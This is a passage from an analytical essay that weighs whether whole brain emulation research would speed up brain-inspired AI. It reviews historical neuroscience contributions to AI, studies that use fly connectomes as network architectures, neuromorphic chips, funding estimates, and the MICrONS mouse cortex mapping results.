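| AI needs the learning rule and any two others | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| AI needs any three, and successes come together | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| AI needs an approximate learning rule and any two others; emulation needs the exact rule | 0.07 | 0.68 |

Brain-inspired AI is ahead in every row, and no choice of probabilities could put emulation ahead, because the example assumes that emulation requires everything the AI requires. That assumption is disputed, so the example can't show that the argument is right. The main replies to the argument are that AI developers might need something that emulation doesn't, such as an understanding of how the brain's parts work together, or might find the brain's components too slow or too strange to be useful.

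### Can people copy a brain without learning how it works?

*Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises a workshop that the Carboncopies Foundation held in March 2019. Koene opened the workshop by raising the worry that emulation research might reveal the insights that make superintelligent AI possible. But when he and Sandberg discussed the question, they concluded that emulation work wouldn't necessarily reveal such insights and might not help AI research very much. According to Wiley, the builders of an emulation mainly need to reproduce what individual neurons do, and they can do this without discovering the algorithms that the neurons carry out together.

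Language models provide some support for this reply. Their developers can read every weight and record every internal signal, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain, yet they still understand only parts of how the models work. A complete emulation might be just as hard to understand, at least for a while.

AI developers didn't have to understand language models to make money from them, and they might not have to understand a piece of emulated brain either. An emulated patch of mouse cortex might be useful even if nobody could explain it, because developers could copy it, enlarge it, connect it to other software and train the result. Whether this would work depends largely on plasticity, the patch's ability to change with experience. There is little reason to prefer a patch that can't learn to an ordinary artificial network, which needs far less computing power. If the patch can learn,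 its makers must already have found a working version of the learning rule.

Koene has also become less confident that researchers can emulate a brain without understanding it. In a later podcast interview, he called it a bit naive to think that people could simply scan a brain, put the mechanisms together and get a working copy. They would have to test whether they had collected the right data and chosen the right model. To check a model of a human hippocampus, a region involved in memory, they would need a fairly good idea of how a human hippocampus works before they could ask whether the model matched a particular person's. He still thought they could copy a person without understanding everything about that person, but they would need to know a great deal about brains in general.

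This concession weakens the reply but doesn't refute it. A scientist can know what healthy activity in the hippocampus looks like, and so recognise a bad model, without being able to write a program that does what the hippocampus does. But each time a team tested a model with some detail removed and found that it still worked, the team would learn that the detail wasn't essential, and AI developers could leave it out too.

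Hanson's comparison with moving software between computers has a related problem. *Against Whole Brain Emulation* argues that writing an emulator for old software is worthwhile because most of the complexity is in the program being moved, and the emulator is comparatively simple. For a brain, the emulator corresponds to the rules for how neurons behave and change. If those rules are simple, a team could write them down and copy everything else from the scan. But if they are as complicated as the evidence on slow plasticity suggests, the team would have to do a lot of science before it could write the emulator, and AI developers could read that science.

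In most scenarios in Sandberg's 2014 forecasting model, neuroscience wasn't the last obstacle, so good models of neurons existed for some time before anybody could build a human emulation. A company with a cheaper use for those models could try it during that time. Today's larger computers may have shortened the gap, but scanning a human brain could still easily take longer than modelling its neurons.

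### Mapping the wiring without finding the learning rule

In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, accepts that emulation research as a whole would probably lead to brain-like AI before it led to an emulation. But he thinks that mapping the brain's wiring, a large part of the work, would contribute little to such AI.

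His reasoning depends on a division of the brain into two systems. In his theory, the cortex, the cerebellum and a few other regions run large learning algorithms. The hypothalamus and brainstem, which lie deep in the brain, contain hundreds of specialised circuits that produce innate drives, possibly including the ones that make people care about each other. Understanding the learning algorithms would help someone build powerful AI, and understanding the circuits for innate drives might help them give it decent motives.

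A map of the cortex mostly records what its learning algorithm has produced. Byrnes compares it to the trained parameters of a machine learning model, which reveal only indirectly how the training worked. Neuroscientists have also studied the cortex for decades and already have detailed maps of small pieces of it. Because its structure is fairly uniform, Byrnes expects mapping the rest to add little. In the hypothalamus, by contrast, each circuit has its own job, and researchers have traced few of them carefully. They know a lot about hunger because obesity is a medical problem, but a complete map would help them find and study many of the other circuits.

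In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne make a similar case for mapping whole mammalian brains. They argue that existing maps of a cubic millimetre of cortex leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. They hope that mapping those structures could lead to better ways to design the reward signals that developers use to train AI.

The distinction between wiring and learning rules is sound and fits the evidence. Researchers have had the worm's wiring for decades, but no one has derived a useful learning algorithm from it, and no one has yet used the fly's wiring to build a whole-brain model that learns as a fly does.

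Cheap mapping could weaken the distinction. A single map shows a brain at only one moment, but a laboratory that could map a mouse brain cheaply could map a hundred of them. It could train some mice for an hour, others for a day and others for a month, then compare their wiring to see what had changed. This evidence about the learning rule would still be indirect, because each animal could be mapped only once, but it would be much better than what researchers have today. Adding molecular labels, which an emulation would probably require, would improve it further. Byrnes's reply is therefore stronger for a single map, or for maps of the deep brain, than for a programme that makes brain mapping routine.

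It also doesn't justify the later stages of emulation research. Running the map requires knowing how its neurons learn, and Byrnes thinks that whoever knows this will be able to build brain-like AI. He defends his pessimism about copying a brain without understanding it in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023). At most, he hopes for a near tie. If a complete human map were already stored on a computer when scientists worked out the learning algorithms, an emulation could follow quickly, and with luck and strict secrecy its makers might have a few years before anyone built other brain-like AI.

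Byrnes lists several reasons why an emulation might arrive later than brain-inspired AI, rather than at the same time. The best way to run the brain's algorithms on a chip may differ from the way neurons run them. A new AI could start in the chip's format, but a person's existing memories would need translating, possibly with losses. An emulation might also need data that the map doesn't contain, and its mind would have to adjust to an unfamiliar body. If scientists understood most but not all of the brain's algorithms, AI developers could fill the gaps with artificial components, while the emulation's builders would have to wait.

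### From neurons to a mind

Another objection is that researchers could have an accurate neuron model and still not know how to build a mind. An engineer who understands transistors perfectly can't deduce from them how to write a chess program. Similarly, a company with a perfect neuron model would have to work out how to connect billions of copies of it, which could be as hard as inventing AI by other means.

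Defenders of the original argument have answered that neurons are better building material than transistors, because evolution shaped them for making nervous systems. The brain is also a working example to copy, and some of its subsystems are simple enough to understand on their own. Researchers have a map of the fly's motion-detecting circuit, for example, so they don't have to guess at its layout.

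Shiu and colleagues' fly model partly supports the objection. Its neurons were simple and identical, yet it predicted feeding well, and its response to sugar almost disappeared when they shuffled the connection weights. Nearly all the useful information was in how the neurons were connected, so a better model of the neuron would have helped little without a map of those connections.

However, a designer doesn't need to know the arrangement if the network can learn it. Modern AI uses artificial neurons much simpler than biological ones and lets training set the connections between them. A realistic neuron model could be valuable in the same way if it came with a rule that made large networks learn quickly from few examples. Without such a rule, the objection is convincing, and even a detailed model of how neurons fire is very unlikely to lead to a powerful AI.

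This makes the learning rule more important than any other component. Blind copying, mapping and firing models all seem fairly safe while nobody knows the rule, and all become more useful once somebody does. In the invented example, the rows that require the learning rule are therefore more realistic than the rows that let AI developers use any three components. Those rows may also understate how long brain-inspired AI would take, since slow plasticity is hard to observe.

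### Does machine learning turn an emulation project into an AI project?

Researchers can't measure everything in a human brain, so they will probably train models to supply some of what is missing. Critics of emulation research argue that this turns an emulation project into an AI project. Training finds a network that works, and most networks that work don't work like a human brain. A team could end up with a system that is very capable but only a little human. It might react like the brain it was modeled on for the first 30 seconds, then slowly become stranger as an artificial learning rule changed its connections.

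Wiley reports that at the 2019 workshop Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of organisations concerned with existential risk, suggested there might be an "uncanny valley" of highly capable emulations that weren't quite human. Losing some of its humanity might even make an emulation better at something, which would give its owners a reason not to repair it.

How far this criticism applies depends on what the researchers train the model to match. When they adjust a model until it responds like a real neuron they have recorded, then test it on new recordings, they are using machine learning as a measuring tool. The result is a better description of that neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues favour learning how structure relates to function in small animals and applying that relation to larger ones, which is mostly this type of work. Any errors it produced would be errors about biology, which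 experiments can expose.

Training a model to succeed at a task is riskier, because the training rewards only success. Lappalainen and colleagues successfully trained their fly vision model this way, but the fixed wiring diagram left few values to find, and even then the training couldn't determine which values were the real fly's. A model of the human brain would have far more unknowns, so task performance would be much weaker evidence of which solution was the brain's.

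A developer could skip the brain map completely and train a large network to predict a person's brain activity and behaviour from past recordings. Some AI researchers think a network could learn faster this way than from text or video alone. The network would imitate the person using better data than the diary model, but it wouldn't be an emulation, because it would have no access to memories that the person hadn't recalled or acted on during the recordings.

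The criticism is strongest for plasticity. Researchers have hardly any recordings of synapses changing over days in an intact brain, so they can't simply fit a learning rule to measurements. They could instead search for a rule that lets the whole model learn useful things, but AI researchers already look for such rules. A rule that worked would be valuable to an AI company whether or not real synapses followed it, and the emulation team might not be able to tell if they did.

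An emulation project moves toward being an AI project when it replaces missing biological data with rewards for performance, not simply when it uses machine learning. Researchers will be most tempted to substitute rewards where biological data are scarcest. A project could reduce the risk by using experiments on cells and small animals to settle its learning rules before it trained anything on tasks. That would be slow, and a team under pressure to show a working brain might not wait.

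The product might also be a poor AI. A hybrid that kept a human brain's detailed wiring would cost far more to run than a leading AI model. According to Wiley, the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel called emulation a terrible way to develop self-improving AI at the same workshop, and thought engineered AI was a better route. A company that wanted a capable system would probably extract the brain's learning rule and discard the rest.

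### What brain-derived methods could add now that other AI leads

When Bostrom wrote in 2014, no AI could hold a sensible conversation on most subjects, and it was natural to see emulation, neuromorphic AI and engineered AI as separate routes, any of which might succeed first. Engineered AI, which isn't modelled on the brain, has since advanced so far that a brain-inspired system built from scratch would have trouble catching up. A new method from neuroscience is more likely to become part of an existing system.

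The start-up Flourish, for example, wants to find the basic algorithms of natural intelligence. *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (Deutscher, 2026) reported its funding in June. RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT може стати застарілим* ("ChatGPT may become obsolete"), which draws on an article in *Wired*, says that Flourish's founder, Thomas Reardon, has recruited more than 20 leading specialists and that the company is buying electron microscopes. The specialists are studying cortical columns, which the company regards as the cortex's basic computing units.

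Flourish expects a full analogue of the human brain to take seven to ten years, but it plans to sell something much sooner. RBC-Ukraine reports that its developers are designing an add-on memory system, based on the hippocampus, that would let AI models learn while people use them. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it can keep notes about its work but doesn't gain skill from experience as an employee does. The company is also negotiating with a chip maker to put its algorithms into mobile processors.

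This shows that investors will pay for partial knowledge of the brain, which makes the argument's fourth step realistic. It doesn't prove that the memory will work. The reported $500 million is more than ten times what the world probably spends on emulation research in a year. Some emulation researchers also want this kind of transfer. Schons describes emulations as a tool for discovering nature's computational solutions so that people can use them elsewhere.

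The lead of other AI has two opposing effects on the argument. The first is that it makes useful transfer easier, because a developer no longer needs enough components to build a complete mind. The language model already supplies knowledge, speech and reasoning, so one good idea about memory or learning could be enough. In the invented example, the chance of a useful transfer would be 0.7 if the learning rule alone were sufficient. AI systems could also help to find such ideas by searching brain data for patterns that a human team would miss.

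But the same lead makes each transfer from neuroscience to AI matter less. A brain-derived method has to beat whatever AI developers have already invented, and they have far more money and can test an idea in days. If they would have found an equally good memory system a year later, then neuroscience sped up AI's progress on memory by only a year. We can use the historical record, as well as argument, to judge how often brain research has helped AI by even that much.

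*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that investing $100 million in emulation before AGI would bring AGI forward by about a day. The estimate is low because neuroscience seems to add little to AI progress, and because emulation would be a small share of the relevant neuroscience. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, a $10 billion programme would bring AGI forward by only about three months.

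That figure is an average, and outcomes may vary widely between projects. Most emulation projects would probably have no noticeable effect on AI. But one that discovered how the brain learns so much from so little experience could have an effect far out of proportion to its budget, and the discovery might come well before anyone had scanned a human brain. If AGI arrives by another route in the next decade or two, there may be no time for such a discovery. A long pause in conventional AI development would provide the time, and would also make the brain's learning rule much more valuable to anyone who wanted to get around the pause.

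## How much has brain research contributed to AI so far?

Brain research gave AI the artificial neuron and one very successful architecture, but its traceable contributions in the past decade have been small. The cases differ in how specific the borrowing was. An engineer who copies a circuit that neuroscientists have measured takes more from the brain than one who invents an algorithm and later learns that rat brains use a similar one.

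### Four historical cases

The clearest case of AI borrowing from brain research is the convolutional network, which dominated image recognition in the 2010s. Starting in 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells responded to an edge at one angle in one place, and others responded to the same edge anywhere within a small area. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that the second type pooled signals from the first. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network that alternated layers modeled on the two cell types, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a related network to read handwritten digits.

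Even LeCun's convolutional network was only partly based on biology. He trained it with backpropagation, which came from mathematics. It also applied the same filter at every position in the image, so what it learned in one part of the image applied everywhere. Neurons in different parts of the cortex can't share synapses in this way.

In reinforcement learning, the theory came before the brain measurements. Richard Sutton's temporal-difference method of 1988 keeps an estimate V of the future reward expected from each situation. After every step, it corrects the estimate in proportion to an error:

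δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, s the old situation, s′ the new one, and γ a discount on later rewards. Sutton drew on mathematics and on psychologists' theories of how animals learn. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like δ. They fire in a burst after an unexpected reward and go quiet when an expected one doesn't arrive. Psychology deserves some credit for the algorithm, but the dopamine recordings only confirmed that brains do something similar.

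Experience replay is a weaker example of brain research contributing to AI. A program stores records of its past experience and trains on them again, usually in random order. Long-Ji Lin introduced the method in 1992 to get more out of limited experience. Two years later, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that hippocampal cells that had fired together while a rat explored did so again while it slept. When DeepMind used replay in its Atari-playing program in 2015, its researchers called the method biologically inspired. The hippocampal findings may have encouraged them to choose replay, but the algorithm already existed.

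Brain research contributed very little to transformers, the basis of today's language models. Google researchers designed them in 2017 to translate text. Their attention mechanism updates the representation of each word using a weighted mixture of the others. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) compare this to circuits in the cortex that adjust a neuron's response according to context. This resemblance doesn't show that anyone copied the circuits. Fellous and colleagues also point out that language models rely on dense matrix multiplication, whereas activity in the brain is sparse.

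The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition sorts 20 major AI innovations by how much neuroscience influenced them. It finds a strong influence on two, the neural network and the convolutional network, a weak influence on five, and none on the other 13. It finds no influence on any of the listed innovations after 2014.

The tally probably undercounts neuroscience's contribution a little. It treats each innovation as independent, so it lists training chatbots on human feedback as having no link to neuroscience, even though that method uses reinforcement learning, which has a weak one. It could also miss recent neuroscience that AI researchers haven't used yet. That can take decades, as with the thirty years between Hubel and Wiesel's first recordings and LeCun's digit reader.

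### From a worm to a language model

The company Liquid AI is a rare case in which one idea can be traced from an animal to a product. Its founders, who worked together at MIT, began with small networks based on the circuit that makes the worm *C. elegans* back away from a tap. In 2020 they published a network of 19 neurons that could keep a car in its lane after a conventional convolutional network had processed the camera images. The neurons were arranged in four layers, like those that lead from sensation to movement in the worm, but the designers chose the individual connections at random within a few rules.

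Their liquid networks, from the same period, kept the worm-inspired neuron and dropped most of the wiring. The state x of each neuron changes according to

dx/dt = −[1/τ + f(x, I)] x + f(x, I) A

where I is the input, τ a time constant, A a learned constant and f a function that the network also learns. Because f appears next to 1/τ, the input affects how quickly the neuron responds as well as its level of activity. The equation resembles a standard model of a synapse between neurons that don't spike, as most of the worm's don't. In 2022 the group published an approximation that avoids solving the equation step by step.

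Liquid AI was founded in 2023 and now makes small language models for phones and other devices. Its LFM2 models, released in July 2025, have 16 blocks. Six use attention, as transformers do, and ten use short convolutions with gates that depend on the input. The company chose this layout by automated search, largely for speed and memory use, and kept it in the LFM2.5 models of January 2026. The gates are the feature closest to the liquid neuron, but AI networks have had input-dependent gates since the 1990s, and the models use none of the worm's wiring. The worm research mainly provided the company's founders and a research programme.

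Other work on the worm suggests why so much biological detail could be left out. *Biological connectomes as a representation for the architecture of artificial neural networks* (Schmidgall, Schuman and Parsa, 2022) turned the worm's movement circuit into artificial networks with varying amounts of biological detail. The circuit helped with movement tasks even without realistic neurons, and its general statistics were useful without the exact wiring. Its structure could hinder performance on unrelated tasks such as classifying images.

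### Do real connectomes make better networks?

Since 2025, several groups have used whole connectomes as AI architectures. They keep an animal's pattern of connections and train other parts of the network for a new task. A high score alone proves little, as with the fly models that play video games.

A better test compares the connectome with a rewired copy. Researchers take two connections, A→B and C→D, and swap their targets to get A→D and C→B. After millions of swaps, every neuron has as many inputs and outputs as before but almost entirely different partners. If the real wiring still performs better than the copy, it must matter which neurons connect to which.

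In *Biological Processing Units* (2025), Yu, Qin and colleagues built a neural network with the wiring of a fly larva's brain, about 3,000 neurons. They kept that wiring fixed and trained only the connections into and out of it. The network classified images slightly better than one with a fixed random layer. Accuracy rose further when they added artificial neurons connected according to the statistics of the larva's wiring, so the exact wiring may not explain the result. Their best chess score, 91.7 percent of puzzles solved, came from a model that also used a conventional search six moves deep.

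*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares an adult fly's connectome with a rewired copy, each trained to control a simulated fly. The real connectome steered more accurately, especially in fast turns. Only the real connectome had connections of different strengths, which made the comparison slightly uneven, but Jin and colleagues report that it also did better when all connections were equally strong. They also treated the neurotransmitter glutamate as excitatory, although it usually inhibits neurons in the fly's brain. If the network walks well with many of its signals reversed, its advantage over the rewired copy probably comes from the broad layout of the wiring.

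The most surprising result comes from tasks that no fly performs. In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, Cho, Kang and Kim (2026) trained networks wired according to the MaleCNS map, setting a new strength for each of its 25.6 million neuron-to-neuron connections. One network added pairs of numbers with totals up to 100. Another matched descriptions in simple English to sequences of touches on a fly's legs. Networks with the real wiring did clearly better than the rewired copies on both tasks, and better than all 20 copies in a larger comparison on the language task.

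There were few training runs, however, and the worst of the four addition runs with real wiring scored only 79 percent. Besides changing which neurons connect to each other, the rewiring removed most two-way connections. About 30 percent of the fly's connections are matched by one running the other way, compared with 0.5 percent in the rewired networks. If two-way connections explain the gain, an engineer could add them without a brain map. Cho and colleagues suggest testing rewired networks that preserve them.

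Other studies found no advantage, or found a disadvantage. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) reproduced an apparent advantage for the wiring of the fly's visual system, but it disappeared when both networks started from the same random values. This test is also weak, because training lasted only five or ten steps and the 250,000 swaps could have moved at most a third of the connections.

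Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026), in *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, found that freely rewired networks were better than the fly's at telling circles from stars. The fly's network outperformed only rewired networks that kept its connection lengths. They claim in the abstract that the fly's network does better at equal wiring cost, but random networks trimmed to the same total connection length also outperformed it. The model gave signals only three steps to cross the brain, which favours random networks because they have more long-range shortcuts.

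*Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a network based on the wiring of the fly's visual system could tell if an approaching object would hit it, even when the video was distorted. A control network with as many connections, but without the detailed wiring, did better under almost every distortion. However, the fly network needed up to 100,000 times less computation than a leading conventional motion-detection model. Garcia-Duran and colleagues attribute this to its small number of connections, which engineers can also achieve by pruning an ordinary network.

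| Study | Task | Real wiring | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Classifying small photographs | 58% | 52%, frozen random layer |
| Jin and colleagues | Steering error in a fast turn | 8.3° | 13.6°, rewired |
| Cho and colleagues | Addition | 92.8% | 67.9%, rewired |
| Cho and colleagues | Matching descriptions to touches (chance is 17%) | 61.6% | 44.2%, rewired |
| Dhiman | Error in judging motion after five training steps | 0.516 | 0.517, partly rewired |
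| Correig-Fraga and colleagues | Circles or stars | 64% | 70%, freely rewired |
| Garcia-Duran and colleagues | Resisting distorted video | Less robust | More robust, same number of connections |

Real brain wiring can therefore help a network learn, and size or number of connections alone can't easily explain Jin's and Cho's results. But evolution didn't optimise this wiring for the tasks AI companies care about. *The Whale That Outswam Evolution* (2026) tested connectomes from six species, including humans, on four tasks, and versions tuned by a search algorithm beat the unmodified originals every time. The tasks in the table are also very small by the standards of current AI. For example, addition up to 100 is useful for comparing networks, but doing it well isn't a reason for a developer to replace a transformer.

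### Training AI on brain recordings

Another approach is to train an ordinary AI model to represent things as a brain does. In 2019 Zhe Li and colleagues recorded neurons in the visual cortex of mice looking at photographs. They trained an image classifier to name objects and to treat two images as similar when the mouse neurons responded to them similarly. The classifier became better at handling noise and adversarial changes (small alterations designed to fool it).

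Much of this benefit may not require brain data. In 2023 members of the same group found that the more robust models relied on coarse features and made less use of fine detail. Blurring the images first also gave some protection.

A related method builds known properties of the visual cortex into the network. In 2020 Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues put a fixed model of the primate primary visual cortex in front of a convolutional network. The resulting network scored 18 percent higher than the ordinary one on distorted and adversarial images combined, but only 3 percent higher than the best existing defence, and it was slightly less accurate on clean images.

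There is some evidence for language too. Omer Moussa and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned speech models on brain scans of people listening to stories, and the models then did better on several tests of meaning. But brain scans provide only hours of blurry data per person, while language models train on trillions of words. The measured gains so far are mostly in robustness and similarity to human brains, and they come from models much smaller than the leading ones.

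### Neuromorphic hardware

Engineers have made real progress on neuromorphic chips, which run brain-like networks. Intel's Loihi 2 handles up to a million artificial neurons per chip. Hala Point, which Intel delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, combines 1,152 of these chips, with 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and draws at most 2,600 watts. A human brain has about 1,300 times as many synapses. SpiNNaker 2, from Dresden and Manchester, is more flexible, with 152 small conventional processors on each chip.

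In 2025 a Sandia team ran the FlyWire connectome on 12 Loihi 2 chips. They reported that it ran orders of magnitude faster than simulations on conventional hardware, and that the advantage grew when fewer neurons were firing. The chips are event-driven, meaning they compute mainly when neurons fire, and emulation needs that efficiency. But fitting the connectome onto the chips was laborious because each core has little memory and some fly neurons have very many connections.

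Comparisons with graphics processors (GPUs) depend heavily on the task. Intel claims more than 15 trillion 8-bit operations a second per watt for Hala Point, compared with about 3 trillion for an Nvidia H100 at its rated peak. However, Intel measured this on a sparse network that suited its chip. In a more practical test, Steven Abreu and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to Loihi 2. In preliminary results, it ran up to three times as fast as transformers on a small GPU made for portable devices and used half the energy. The leading AI models are far larger and run on data-centre GPUs.

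Memory is the main obstacle to scaling up neuromorphic chips. They usually keep everything in SRAM, a fast on-chip memory. Fellous and colleagues say SRAM costs more than 20 times as much per bit as ordinary DRAM, and conclude that today's chips are limited to small recognition tasks. Switching to DRAM would create a different problem, because DRAM works best when a program reads memory in a predictable order, and spikes arrive unpredictably.

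Even a perfect neuromorphic chip would run the same network on less power without making it more intelligent. Using less power can lead to better AI indirectly, by letting developers train larger models or run them for longer, but a more efficient GPU would do the same. For the chip to add something new, someone would have to find a learning method that works better than backpropagation and suits spiking hardware.

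### Groups looking for the brain's learning rules

Several groups are looking for such methods, with very different amounts of published evidence.

- The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Jeff Hawkins's company Numenta, has released the code for Monty. This system learns the shapes of objects by moving a simulated sensor over them, and it uses simple associations instead of backpropagation. In 2025 the project reported tests on 77 household objects.
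- Sakana AI in Tokyo published its Continuous Thought Machine in 2025. Its artificial neurons each process their own recent history, and the network uses the timing of their activity to represent information. However, Sakana trained it with ordinary gradient descent, so it borrows from the brain's dynamics and leaves the learning rule alone.
- Three of the researchers behind *Biological Processing Units* work at Pomegranate Intelligence in Baltimore. The paper is an early attempt to use connectomes in AI, but its connectome has fixed connections and doesn't learn.
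- Flourish has the most money, but press reports about its planned memory system contain no test results that outsiders could check.

None of these groups has published a brain-derived learning rule that beats backpropagation on a task that matters commercially.

### Would $100 million bring AGI forward by a day?

The memo's one-day estimate multiplies two fractions. The first is neuroscience's contribution to the pace of AI progress, which the memo puts at 3 percent on average. The second is the size of the investment compared with a year's spending on neuroscience relevant to AI. At $1 billion to $2 billion a year, $100 million is about 7 percent. The result is

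0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

The number of years until AGI cancels out, because a longer wait gives neuroscience more time to help but also makes $100 million a smaller share of what the field spends in that time.

Both inputs are uncertain. The memo supports the 3 percent partly with the historical tally and partly with a comparison of budgets, in which AI industry spending is perhaps 50 times spending on the relevant neuroscience. The budget comparison is weak evidence, since companies often neglect basic research whose benefits they can't keep to themselves. The memo also gives three different figures for neuroscience spending, from $0.5 billion to $4 billion a year. Using the lowest would raise the estimate to 2.2 days, and using the highest would reduce it to about seven hours.

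A bigger problem is that averages are a poor guide to rare discoveries. The memo includes a brief scenario in which neuroscience has a 20 percent chance per decade of finding something fundamental that speeds up AI by five years. That raises the estimate to 2.6 days, if the $100 million is no more likely to produce the discovery than any other $100 million of neuroscience spending. But a project aimed at plasticity could be much more likely to find a learning rule than an average neuroscience laboratory. The last two rows below use invented chances to show how much this could change the estimate.

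| Assumption | Average speed-up from $100 million | Speed-up if the discovery happens |
|---|---|---|
| The memo's central estimate | 0.8 days | None assumed |
| 20% chance per decade across all relevant neuroscience | 2.6 days | 5 years |
| 1% chance that the project finds a useful learning rule | 4 days | 1 year |
| 5% chance that the project finds a fundamental one | 3 months | 5 years |

The estimate in the last row looks too high. There is no recorded case of synapse measurements giving AI developers a learning rule they adopted. A five-year speed-up is also impossible if AGI is less than five years away. A few days is a reasonable average speed-up for most emulation projects, especially those that mainly map wiring.

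## What does emulation research give to neuroscience and medicine?

Neuroscientists can use the instruments and maps needed for emulation long before anyone has an emulation. Virtual lesions, drug tests and disease models take longer to become useful, because researchers can trust them only after showing that the model responds as living tissue does.

Many of the early benefits come from laboratories that have no interest in emulation. *Barcoded Rabies In Situ Connectomics for high-throughput reconstruction of neural circuits* (Becalick, Blot and colleagues, 2026) uses rabies viruses that each carry a random genetic barcode. The virus spreads from an infected neuron to the cells that send it signals, so researchers can match barcodes to identify the inputs to hundreds of neurons at once, including inputs from distant cells.

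The best example of an early benefit is MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks). IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services, started the programme hoping to improve machine learning by studying cortical circuits. Its main product so far has been a public resource for neuroscience.

### Recording and mapping a cubic millimetre

In 1979 Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, wrote that it was no use asking for "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue" and the firing of all its neurons. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how the MICrONS team came close to providing both, using a single mouse.

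The work began at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston with a mouse whose excitatory neurons glowed when active. Researchers held its head still above a treadmill and recorded 14 scans over a week, showing it about 84 minutes of video in each. Most of the video was ten-second clips of films, sports and computer-generated scenes, and the rest was artificial moving patterns. The team showed six clips ten times per scan to measure how consistently each neuron responded. Together the scans covered about 76,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex and three neighbouring areas.

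Baylor then sent the mouse to the Allen Institute in Seattle, where technicians removed the same piece of cortex and cut it into almost 28,000 slices, each 40 nanometres thick. People watched the cutting machine around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it before it ruined several slices in a row. Five electron microscopes took six months to image the slices. At Princeton, software traced more than 200,000 cells and detected 524 million synapses. In test areas that people had marked by hand, it found 89 percent of the synapses, and 96 percent of those it reported were real.

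To link the recordings to the wiring, experts looked for the same cell bodies and blood vessels in both sets of images. They matched about 15,400 neurons by hand.

Crick's request is still only partly met. By September 2024, people and programs had made more than a million corrections to the map, but only 1,433 of the roughly 84,000 neurons in the part of the tissue where proofreading took place had proofread axons. Some of those axons are incomplete. A full-time proofreader can make 400 to 600 axon extensions a week, and one axon can need up to 1,000 edits.

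Anyone can explore the map online, and some discoveries have been accidental. The Transmitter's *Inhibitory cells work in concert to orchestrate neuronal activity in mouse brain* reports that a student noticed immature support cells swallowing axons, and someone else found a blood vessel running through the body of a neuron.

### Which neurons connect to which

Two neurons can form a synapse only where their branches come close together. Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, asked whether closeness was enough to explain the wiring. They took 148 neurons with proofread axons and compared each one with three groups of cells:

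- neurons it connected to;
- neurons whose dendrites came within 5 micrometres of its axon without forming a synapse;
- neurons in the same region whose dendrites its axon never came near.

The connected neurons responded to films more like the original neuron than the near misses did, and the near misses responded more like it than the distant neurons did. This pattern held both within and between visual areas. Closeness alone doesn't explain it, because then the connected neurons and the near misses should have been equally similar to the original neuron.

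Ding and colleagues then separated what a neuron responds to, such as a particular pattern, from where in the mouse's view it responds. Axons tended to run alongside the dendrites of neurons that were similar in either way. But once two neurons were this close, only a preference for the same features made a synapse more likely. The targets of any one neuron also resembled each other more than this rule predicts.

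The rule is a tendency and can't predict individual connections. The correlation between two neurons' similarity and the size of their synapse was 0.032, so similarity accounts for about 0.1 percent of the variation in size. The data come from one mouse. To explore the rule's purpose, Ding and colleagues trained an artificial network of 1,000 units to classify images. The network developed the same preference for connecting similar units, and deleting those connections damaged its performance more than deleting random ones of equal strength. This suggests that the rule could help a brain see, but doesn't show that it does so in mice.

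Another MICrONS study examined 164 inhibitory neurons and 1,183 excitatory ones. The Transmitter reports that the inhibitory neurons favoured particular types of excitatory cell, and that very different kinds of inhibitory neuron sometimes shared targets. A model that spreads inhibition evenly over nearby cells would leave out this organisation.

### A model that outlived its mouse

Researchers can test new videos on a model of the MICrONS mouse's visual cortex, although they can no longer show them to the mouse itself. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, which consists of four networks trained together. One uses the mouse's eye position to estimate what it saw, and another represents its running and pupil size. A large core network converts the video into visual features, and a readout network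 combines those features to predict each neuron's activity.

They trained the core on recordings from eight mice, then froze it and fitted only the other three parts to each new mouse. To score the model, they compared its predictions with recordings it hadn't trained on. Neurons respond a little differently each time, so even a perfect model couldn't match a recording exactly. The score allows for this:

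CC_norm = CC / CC_max

CC is the correlation between the prediction and the recording, and CC_max is the highest correlation a perfect model could reach. If noise limits a perfect model to 0.5 and the tested model reaches 0.35, the tested model's score is 0.35/0.5 = 0.7.

With the shared core, the model needed less than 30 minutes of recordings from each new mouse to pass a median score of 0.65 on new films, while models trained from scratch needed more than an hour. The shared core also helped with types of image absent from the training, including still photographs, flashing dots and drifting striped patches. On the striped patches, the model scored above 0.55 after training on only 16 minutes of film. For the 11 percent of neurons most sensitive to the angle of an edge, the model's estimate of the preferred angle was typically within about 4 degrees of the measured one.

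These are good results, but they cover passive viewing in one part of the brain. Researchers also can't use the model to find out which synapses produced a response, because it leaves out the wiring.

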